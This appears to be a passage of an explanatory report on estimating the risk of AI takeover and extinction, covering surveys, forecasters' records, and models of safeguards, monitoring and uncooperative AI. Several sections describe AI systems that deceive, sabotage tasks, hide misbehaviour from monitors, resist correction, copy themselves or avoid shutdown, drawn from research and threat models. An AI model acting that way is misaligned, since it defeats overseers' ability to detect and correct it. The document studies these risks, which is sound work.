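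The survey also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, for example by a regime that becomes permanent, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Work on making the future better, rather than just avoiding disaster, scored +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI after 2032 wanted clearly less work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more. Respondents also chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and US–China relations were among the most popular choices, and only 15% chose technical AI safety research.

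The −0.14 comes from a question about changing the present allocation of resources, so it doesn't show that respondents think misaligned AI is harmless. A respondent could think misalignment is the greatest danger and still think human takeover gets too little attention by comparison. Some people may also have voted for more of everything without considering where the resources would come from.

One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular outlook, given them memos urging more work on human takeover, and then presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. An organiser accepted that a meeting about existential risk selects for a certain kind of person, but replied that attendees' votes had largely decided which memos got attention and that many people had probably answered before reading them. This is a reasonable defence of the spending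 answers but not of the risk estimates, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has little reason to make a career of reducing it, or to attend.

### Predictions by individuals

In a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the true figure was lower, because governments might slow development down. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of takeover from the first lecture: AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them, even the American president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

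A few days later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of a takeover within the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current trajectory.

In 2023 Christiano put the chance of takeover by human-built AI systems at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it. In 2026 he gave roughly the same odds for the next three years, again assuming a world without much caution, although the two conditions aren't identical.

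Other well-known people have given looser figures. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%, that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and that Dario Amodei's figure for things going "really, really badly" was 25%. It also reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that such numbers are gut feelings, which presumably includes his own.

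### What most AI researchers worry about

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. They deliberately didn't ask for the probability of a catastrophe, because they think surveys that do so hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. Instead, they asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the researchers prioritized existential risk.

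*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3.4% of 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. Karanam, the main coder, read the answers and sorted them by hand into 50 topics, placing some under more than one. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Karanam acknowledges that the existential risk figure leaves out related worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Even if no answer covered more than one of these three topics, together they would account for only 8.4% of answers.

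The question behind the 3% asked people to rank their worries, so the result can't show that AI researchers have dismissed the danger, though headlines can make it sound that way. A researcher might think extinction 5% likely, which was the median answer to some of Grace and colleagues' questions in 2023, and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Some of the top categories might also include catastrophes. Karanam notes that few of the people who mentioned misuse said what kind they had in mind, so engineered pandemics and student cheating could be counted under the same heading. The answers are also from 2025 at the latest, before AI's advances of 2026. The survey does show that most AI researchers don't share the priorities of the 59 people at the summit.

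### Why argument changes so few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried to bring the two sides together in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded them for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert ended with a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, counting all causes. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI, where the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.38%. Across both groups, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Few participants, even the most active, changed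 their minds.

The set-up may partly explain this. Participants mostly exchanged written comments, and one recalled having forgotten the details of a forecast by the time anyone replied. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts also weren't typical of their professions, since about 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases too, which suggests that something more general than beliefs about AI affected their answers.

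In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more conversation. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the concerned experts. For eight weeks the participants read, forecast and argued, online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

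The project defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years, so a permanent dictatorship over a rich world wouldn't count. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10% and the median concerned participant at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Half of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after GPT-4.

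On some other questions the two sides were surprisingly close:

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

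"Severe harm" included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics expected AI to become very capable and didn't expect it to stay safe forever, but they thought it would take another three or four centuries to replace people as the main force in history.

Rosenberg and colleagues traced the remaining gap to four disagreements:

- how long AI will take to far surpass humans at everything that matters
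- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill every last person
- how well society will respond to the danger

These reflected a disagreement about what to treat as normal. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

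Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would become known by 2030 and would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

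It may seem odd that even a very good question does so little. The reason is that a person's current estimate is already an average over the answers that person expects. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant at 25% and a question that has a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. The reassuring answer would cut the estimate to 6.2%, and the other would raise it to 29.7%. The average has to come out where the person started:

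0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Only the unlikely answer changes the estimate by a large amount, and the most probable result is a rise of less than five points. In the matching example, an alarming answer raises a sceptic's estimate from 1% to 3.4%, still far below where most concerned people begin.

The two sides also wanted different evidence. Concerned participants would have changed their estimates most in response to news about alignment research. Sceptics wanted evidence of lethal new technologies or actual demonstrations of AI seeking power. Neither side gave much weight to AI's near-term effects on the economy. Both would have taken notice if their peers changed their minds, which may be sensible deference but could also keep each group from changing its view.

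Axios mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, which may be some of the evidence the sceptics asked for. But it adds that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

Another explanation for scepticism is that the sceptics don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found two clusters of belief. Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Experts in the other see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Still, 77% of those surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic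 risks.

Many of the experts barely knew the vocabulary of AI safety. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew less were also less worried. Of those unfamiliar with "scalable oversight" (ways for humans to supervise AI that is more capable than they are), 41% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who were familiar with it.

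Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement, but the correlations are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the terms. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, and only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied.

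Field's own experiment also counts against the explanation. Participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or another technology, and their opinions barely changed. One passage is a weak test, but Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, could summarise their opponents' case well, and still put the risk at 0.12% at the end. Ignorance may explain why many AI researchers haven't thought about the risk, but it doesn't explain why well-informed people's estimates differ by a factor of more than 100.

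### How accurate the forecasters have been

Forecasters' track records might settle the matter if argument can't. The Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individually neither could beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

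Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across four AI questions including this one, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate technology in general.

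Later forecasts also tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these in September 2026. That summer, leading forecasters had given this a 5% chance of happening in 2026, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). The forecasters included AI systems, which now match the best humans on ordinary questions.

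Todd's own record was mixed. As a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, Todd predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

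One group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The median was 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but fairly close on most other benchmarks. The choice of forecasters seems to matter a great deal, even for a question that has a clear answer within a year or two.

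People who underestimated AI's progress should raise their estimates of its dangers somewhat, since Wave 9's experts thought catastrophe about five times as likely by 2100 with rapid progress as with slow. But the risk also depends on whether alignment works and on what governments do, so underestimating progress doesn't necessarily mean underestimating the danger. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots, AI agents and the rough size of training runs, but his predictions about politics and culture, including a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, mostly failed. Nardo's explanation is that people can forecast AI's abilities by extending a trend on a graph, but have no such graph for how the public will react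 to a disaster.

In the tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. Participants who were good at predicting other participants' answers did give lower estimates of risk, but nobody yet knows whether people with that skill are also more accurate about extinction.

Waiting for the outcome wouldn't help much either. Suppose you trust the sceptics at 0.12% and the concerned participants at 20% equally, and the year 2100 arrives without a catastrophe. The sceptics had given this a probability of 99.88% and the concerned participants 80%. By the usual rule for updating beliefs, your confidence in the sceptics should rise from 50% to

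0.9988 ÷ (0.9988 + 0.80) = 55.5%

More than 70 years of survival would therefore be very weak evidence for one group over the other. Weather forecasters can check whether their 20% forecasts are too high because they make hundreds of them, but there is only one transition to superintelligence.

Small probabilities are also hard to state consistently. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who think about probabilities more often. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would turn an estimate of 20% into 0.02%.

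### Whether such numbers can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. In their account, people trust a probability because it comes from past frequencies, a well-tested theory of how the event would happen, or someone with a proven record of judging such events. AI-caused extinction has no past cases to count, and nobody has a theory of it like the one astronomers use to track asteroids. A good record of forecasting elections or benchmark results doesn't show skill at judging rare, unprecedented disasters. They conclude that the estimates are feelings expressed as numbers, which makes them look more rigorous than they are.

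Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept even if they hold different views, and that someone else's gut feeling about extinction is not such a reason. They therefore favour policies that would be worth having across a wide range of risk estimates.

The usual reply is that every decision implies a probability, whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of catastrophe by a fifth, and a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the measure's cost. The measure is then worth its cost if the risk is above 0.5%, because 0.5% × 1/5 × 1,000 = 1. A government that accepts these figures but rejects the measure is acting as if the risk were below 0.5%. If it refuses to estimate the risk, it still makes that judgement, but others find it harder to examine. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting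 Research Institute's research director, argues similarly in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that experts and accurate forecasters might both be wrong, but publishing their numbers lets others see their starting point and say how far they disagree.

This reply shows that governments can't avoid making a judgement, but it doesn't improve the available estimates. It can also justify almost anything, because if the loss is large enough, even a one in a billion chance would support very harsh restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government would need a firmer basis than that.

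Whether the dispute matters in practice depends on how much a measure costs. In the example, the measure is worth its cost at the concerned participants' estimate of 20% but not at the sceptics' 0.12%. If it cost a tenth as much, the threshold would fall to 0.05% and both groups should support it. Several of Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics reasoned this way. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote, and another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Governments therefore don't need to know who is right before adopting cheap measures, but they do for an expensive one, such as a long halt to AI development. They would also need to know how much the expensive measure lowers the risk. The example assumed a fifth, but this is no easier to estimate than the risk itself.

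## How can the effect of an intervention on the risk be estimated?

To estimate how much an intervention, such as a law or research programme, lowers the risk of existential catastrophe, people model how a catastrophe would happen, change the part of the model that the intervention affects and recalculate the risk. They use a model because nobody can observe the future both with and without the intervention. The estimate depends on the model's structure as well as on the numbers put into it.

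### Chains of premises

The simplest structure is a chain of steps that must all happen. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used one in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, meaning systems that try to gain resources and influence because these help with almost any goal. Carlsmith split the path to a catastrophe before 2070 into six steps, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. The result was about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to about 10%.

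In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates adapted the chain into a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions assumed that someone builds AGI and set no deadline for the catastrophe.

| Step, given the steps above it | Average, all respondents | Average, experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
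| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that still looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| The damage grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
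| **All six steps multiplied** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Direct estimate of the same risk** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

An intervention that halves the probability of any one step halves the overall risk. If alignment research cut the probability of the second step from 72.8% to 36.4%, the overall risk would fall from 18.7% to about 9.4%. This assumes that the research doesn't also make companies confident enough to give AGI more power, which would make the fourth step more likely.

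Chains can understate the risk because they count every departure from the sequence as safe. Bates's third step, for example, excludes cases in which someone deliberately uses AGI to cause a catastrophe. That was reasonable, since Bates wanted to measure the risk from out-of-control AI, but it means that 18.7% is not the total risk from AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise notes that an intervention that blocks an essential step lowers the risk from one pathway, but other routes to the same outcome may remain open.

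It's also hard to estimate the probability of a later step as if the earlier ones had already happened. If companies have built misaligned AGI and given it a lot of power, the world has turned out more dangerous than most people expected, and the probabilities for the remaining steps should reflect that. Someone who forgets this will give every step a moderately cautious probability, and the product shrinks quickly as steps are added. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, and ten multiply to 11%, so describing the same story in more detail can seem to make it less likely.

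Bates's respondents may have made this mistake, since both groups gave higher figures when asked for the risk directly. But the difference could also arise if the same people gave high answers to most of the questions, because multiplying the group's averages would then give a lower figure than multiplying each person's answers and averaging the results.

### Uncertainty about each step

Bates, however, was mainly concerned that an average hides how uncertain people are about each step. Bates therefore used a method by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord that takes a range of values for each step instead of a single number. Many of the resulting products are very small, since one low value makes the whole product low. Bates put the best estimate of the risk at 1.6% and concluded that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

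Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Multiplying the averages gives 50% × 50%, or 25%. But there are four equally likely combinations, with risks of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, so the risk is at most 9% in three cases out of four.

But the average of those four risks is still 25%. If the uncertainties about different steps are independent, taking them into account spreads out the possible risks without lowering their average. So a figure as low as 1.6% must describe a typical case, not the average of the survey's answers. Someone deciding whether a safety measure is worthwhile needs the average, because most of the expected harm comes from the few cases where the risk is very high. In the two-step example, a single combination accounts for 81% of the expected harm.

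The average does change if the uncertainties are linked. Suppose the two steps are either both at 90% or both at 10%, perhaps because AI that is hard to align is also hard to contain. The risk is then either 81% or 1%, and the average is 41% instead of 25%.

Despite these objections, Bates's advice that funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low still holds. Bates thinks the best early sign is whether alignment proves easy. A very expensive measure might be worthwhile if the risk is 81% and a waste if it is 1%, so learning which is true could be more useful than slightly improving the estimate of the average.

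### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity could survive. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction. A world in which AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom counts as survival, so their figures leave out some AI takeovers. They consider four "survival stories", each with its own difficulty:

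- Technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Recent progress, and the money and talent going into AI, make this doubtful.
- Humanity bans the research. The whole world would have to agree, although each country and company would gain by carrying on.
- Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity. Competition for resources, and people's attempts to control AI, could bring its goals into conflict with ours.
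- People reliably detect and disable any AI with destructive goals. The more powerful AI becomes, the more reliable this has to be, and there are limits to how reliable people can make it.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has an independent 90% chance of failing, the risk is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is about 6%, and at 10% it is 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues think the last estimate is unreasonably optimistic and that the risk is at least 5%. Even someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that technical barriers or a ban will save us must give the other two a combined 75% chance to keep the risk down to 5%.

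In this model, improving one safeguard reduces the risk by the fall in its chance of failure multiplied by the chance that all the others fail. The table shows the effect of an intervention that cuts one safeguard's chance of failure from 0.9 to 0.8.

| Chance that each of the other three fails | Risk before | Risk after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 65.6% | 58.3% | 7.3 |
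| 0.5 | 11.25% | 10% | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.09% | 0.08% | 0.01 |

The improvement removes a ninth of the risk in every row, so the absolute reduction is much larger when the risk is large. Someone who expects the other safeguards to fail therefore has almost six times as much reason to pay for the improvement as someone who thinks each has an even chance of working.

The opposite is true if the measures all have to work, instead of being backups for each other. Monitoring an AI system does little good if nobody is able or willing to shut it down. Suppose survival needs four things to go right, and an intervention raises the chance of one of them from 10% to 20%. The chance of survival rises by 7.3 percentage points if each of the others has a 90% chance of going right, but by only 0.01 points if each has a 10% chance. People who are pessimistic about the other measures should therefore value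 an intervention more than optimists do if one success is enough, but less if everything has to work.

### Safeguards that fail together

Cappelen and colleagues ask for the chance that each safeguard fails given that the previous ones have failed, so they don't have to assume that the safeguards are independent. Multiplying these conditional probabilities always gives the correct chance that all the safeguards fail. People make mistakes when they instead use each safeguard's overall failure rate, because a cause that defeats one safeguard may also defeat the others.

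Say alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it's hard, each of four safeguards fails with probability 0.9, and if it's easy, each fails with probability 0.1. Each safeguard then fails half the time overall, and someone who assumed independence would put the risk at 6%. The correct figure is

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 33%

Each safeguard is more likely to fail when the ones before it have failed. The first fails half the time, but the second fails 82% of the time when the first has failed, and the fourth fails 90% of the time when the first three have, because three failures make it almost certain that alignment is hard. A safeguard's record in ordinary conditions can therefore be a poor guide to how well it would work after the others have failed.

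Correlation also changes which improvements are worth making. Cutting a safeguard's failure rate from 90% to 80% when alignment is hard lowers the overall risk by 3.6 percentage points, while cutting it from 10% to zero when alignment is easy lowers it by 0.005 points. Both changes make the safeguard five points more reliable on average.

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that failures may be correlated in practice because essential institutions may come to depend on the same AI models and infrastructure. For instance, if a company uses copies of one model to write code, review it and watch for misbehaviour, a flaw in that model could compromise all three tasks. Adding a second safeguard built on a different model might reduce the risk more than improving the first, even if the second is less reliable when tested alone.

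Improving one safeguard can weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans more powerful AI, and in 2040 a system that can get around the technology destroys humanity. In the four-safeguard model, suppose each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing, and an intervention lowers that chance to 80% for detection but removes any chance of a ban. The risk falls from 65.6% to 64.8%, a drop of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.3 if the chance of a ban had stayed the same.

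They conclude that people who put their hopes in a ban should work to make one more likely to follow an accident or near miss. They don't argue that people should let accidents happen, since preventing an accident avoids its direct harm and often barely affects the chance of a ban. The size of the side effect is also very hard to estimate, so the story mainly shows that anyone who changes one number in the model should check whether the others still hold.

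### A model of cooperative and uncooperative AI

These models treat each safeguard as a single event that succeeds or fails. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, instead models a contest that continues as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. It divides that work into cooperative labour, which supports human oversight, and uncooperative labour, which resists correction and tends to produce successors that do the same. The division is by task, so one AI system can contribute both kinds of labour.

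The model uses these quantities:

- u is the uncooperative share of AI labour, and c = 1 − u is the cooperative share
- h is the amount of human labour relative to AI labour, which shrinks as AI labour grows
- k is leakage, the share of work by people and cooperative AI that accidentally produces uncooperative AI
- r is how well uncooperative AI reproduces itself compared with cooperative AI
- f is the share of misbehaviour that developers have both found and learned to fix

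In the central case, where leakage is the same for people and AI, the amount of new uncooperative labour is

N = (1 − f) × (k × (c + h) + r × u)

The second bracket adds what people and cooperative AI produce by accident to what uncooperative AI produces itself, and 1 − f is the part that developers fail to stop. The uncooperative share then moves towards its share of everything new:

change in u = 1.75 × (N ÷ all new labour − u)

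The model measures change against the growth of AI labour instead of calendar time, so faster AI progress makes events happen sooner without altering their course. The value 1.75 reflects how quickly new AI systems replace old ones. It affects the speed of change but not the end state.

The share f comes from a second contest. Let b be the stock of problems that developers have found but not fixed, s the stock they have fixed, and e the stock of ways for misbehaviour to escape notice, all relative to the amount of AI labour. Then f = s ÷ (b + s + e), and the stocks change as follows:

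change in b = newly found problems − ρb − b

change in s = ρb − s

change in e = new ways to escape notice − e

Here ρ is the rate at which developers fix the problems they know about. The last term in each line is there because a fixed amount of monitoring covers a smaller share of a growing AI workforce. People and cooperative AI find problems. Misbehaviour gets harder to notice partly because uncooperative AI works to hide it, and partly because larger, more complex systems are harder to monitor even if they hide nothing.

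EleutherAI took its starting values from public data where it could. OpenAI's monitoring of its models found deception rates between 1.6% and 4.8%, and Google DeepMind's tests found sabotage in about 2% to 3% of simulated tasks. EleutherAI chose 2.5% for observed misbehaviour and assumed that developers notice half of it, which makes u 5% today. In five recent Anthropic model reports, known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months, which gives a ρ of 1.27 if AI labour doubles every five months. These values imply that developers have found and fixed about 28% of misbehaviour. EleutherAI also assumed that human labour currently counts five times as much as AI labour, so leakage must be about 6% to keep u at 5%. There was no useful measurement of r, so EleutherAI set it to 1, meaning that both kinds of AI reproduce equally well.

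With these values, the uncooperative share rises from 5% and settles at about 25%, even though leakage stays the same. Today people do most of the work, so accidents account for almost 90% of new uncooperative labour before any fixes. As people do less of the work, uncooperative AI's own reproduction becomes the main source. When the share is 25%, cooperative AI accidentally adds uncooperative labour equal to about 5% of AI labour, and uncooperative AI reproduces its own 25%. Developers stop about a fifth of this 30%, which leaves 24%. The work lost through fixes also reduces the total, so the share stays at about 25%.

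The 25% is a share of AI labour and not the probability of a takeover. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high-risk, though it calls that line somewhat arbitrary, and worked out which single changes would keep the share below it:

| What changes | Central value | Needed to stay below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI | 6.2% | About half as much |
| Reproduction of uncooperative AI, compared with cooperative AI | 1 | Below 0.7 |
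| Monitoring effort | Today's level | About 3 times as much |
| Rate of fixing known problems | 1.27 | About 6 times as fast |

Fixing known problems faster helps only up to a point, because developers can only fix what they have found. Even an extremely high rate of fixing leaves about 8% of AI labour uncooperative. Changing the initial uncooperative share, or how much human developers leak, makes no lasting difference because people end up doing so little of the work.

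Based on these results, EleutherAI suggests spending about three times as much on safety. This assumes that tripling spending would triple monitoring. When EleutherAI applied the model to the scenario *AI 2027*, it thought it plausible that research output rises only in proportion to the square root of investment. If the same is true of monitoring, tripling it would take nine times the money.

Small changes in r have a very large effect on the outcome. David Johnston, who built the model, reports in *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* that raising r by just 3% to 4% leads to a full takeover. But the model also treats all of today's misbehaviour as able to reproduce itself, when almost none of it can. If only a tenth ever could, the uncooperative share would end at about 1.5%. Johnston doesn't put much weight on the outputs as predictions, which seems right when plausible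 values lead to anything from 1.5% to 100%.

EleutherAI also ran the model with many combinations of values and found that 35% of the runs stayed below the 10% line. This isn't a 35% chance of safety, because the ranges for several values were rough guesses. Letting leakage and reproduction vary over time lowered the share to between 20% and 29%, because the damage from a bad period can be permanent, unlike the safety gained in a good one.

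Existing data agree with one of the model's predictions but lend it little support, because almost anyone would expect better tests to find more misbehaviour. Anthropic tended to find more when it retested the same AI models with newer methods. The model's results about levers are more useful than the 25%. For example, the limit on what fixing known problems can achieve doesn't depend on guessing r exactly, and it gives developers a reason to work on detection first.

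### Log-odds and the success curve

Someone without a detailed model can still describe an intervention by how far it moves the log-odds of survival, the logarithm of the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Even odds have log-odds of 0. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains that the log-odds scale stretches out probabilities near 0 and 1, where small differences can matter a lot. Plotting probability against log-odds gives the S-shaped logistic curve, which is almost flat at both ends and steepest in the middle.

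Adding 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.65, wherever they start. The effect on the probability varies:

| Chance of survival before | Chance after adding 0.5 to the log-odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.06 |
| 5% | 8% | 3 |
| 50% | 62% | 12 |
| 95% | 97% | 2 |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a well-known pessimist about AI, has argued that people should try to maximise humanity's log-odds of survival. His reason, quoted in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, is that if humanity is in the "basement of the logistic success curve", people will struggle to stay motivated, "since doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%".

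Measuring an intervention's effect in log-odds reveals progress that is negligible in percentage points but could add up. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1% and a project doubles the odds. On its own, it adds only 0.1 percentage points. Ten such projects would raise the chance to about 51%, and the last would add almost 17 points, even though it doubled the odds just as the first did. Whether the early projects are worthwhile depends on whether enough others will follow.

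Maximising average log-odds, though, can lead to bad choices. If one plan is certain to give a 0.5% chance of survival and another is equally likely to give 0.1% or 1%, the second has the higher overall chance, at 0.55%. But its average log-odds are lower, equivalent to a chance of about 0.3%, so someone maximising them would choose the first plan, which is more likely to end in catastrophe. It's safer to use log-odds to describe progress and probabilities to choose between plans.

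An intervention doesn't necessarily add the same log-odds in every situation either. In the four-safeguard model, cutting one safeguard's failure rate from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.31 to the log-odds if the others fail at 0.9, but 0.13 if they fail at 0.5. An intervention that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds barely reduces the risk if catastrophe is almost certain. With independent safeguards, though, an intervention reduces the risk more the worse the other safeguards are. Yudkowsky's view makes much more sense if survival needs many things to go right than if one good safeguard would be enough.

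Extreme pessimists should also allow for being wrong. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the chance of survival is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it's 50%. An intervention that adds 0.5 to the log-odds of survival in both cases raises the expected chance of survival by about 1.3 percentage points, and 95% of that gain comes from the 50% case.

*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommends a similar attitude, taken from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and plays as if one will come. Commenters objected that card players know their outs, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Someone who wrongly assumes only one route is left may gamble recklessly on it and close off better ones. The 1.3-point calculation has the same weakness, because it includes the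 intervention's benefit in the hopeful case but no possible harm in the other.

### Asking for the effect directly

The quickest method is to ask someone to estimate the risk with and without the intervention. For example, in an online discussion, Christiano put the probability of a takeover by human-built AI at 15% overall and 50% if nobody tried to avoid one. The difference of 35 percentage points is his estimate of how much all the efforts he expected would together reduce the risk. It doesn't show the effect of one more researcher or law, which could be much larger or smaller than an average share of that reduction.

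Christiano also doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent condition. Companies would fix some dangerous behaviour just to sell a product that works, and there is no clear line between that and an effort to avoid takeover. He thought the chance of takeover might be 80% to 90% if nobody ever made any effort to avoid it, even long after people had built the first powerful AI.

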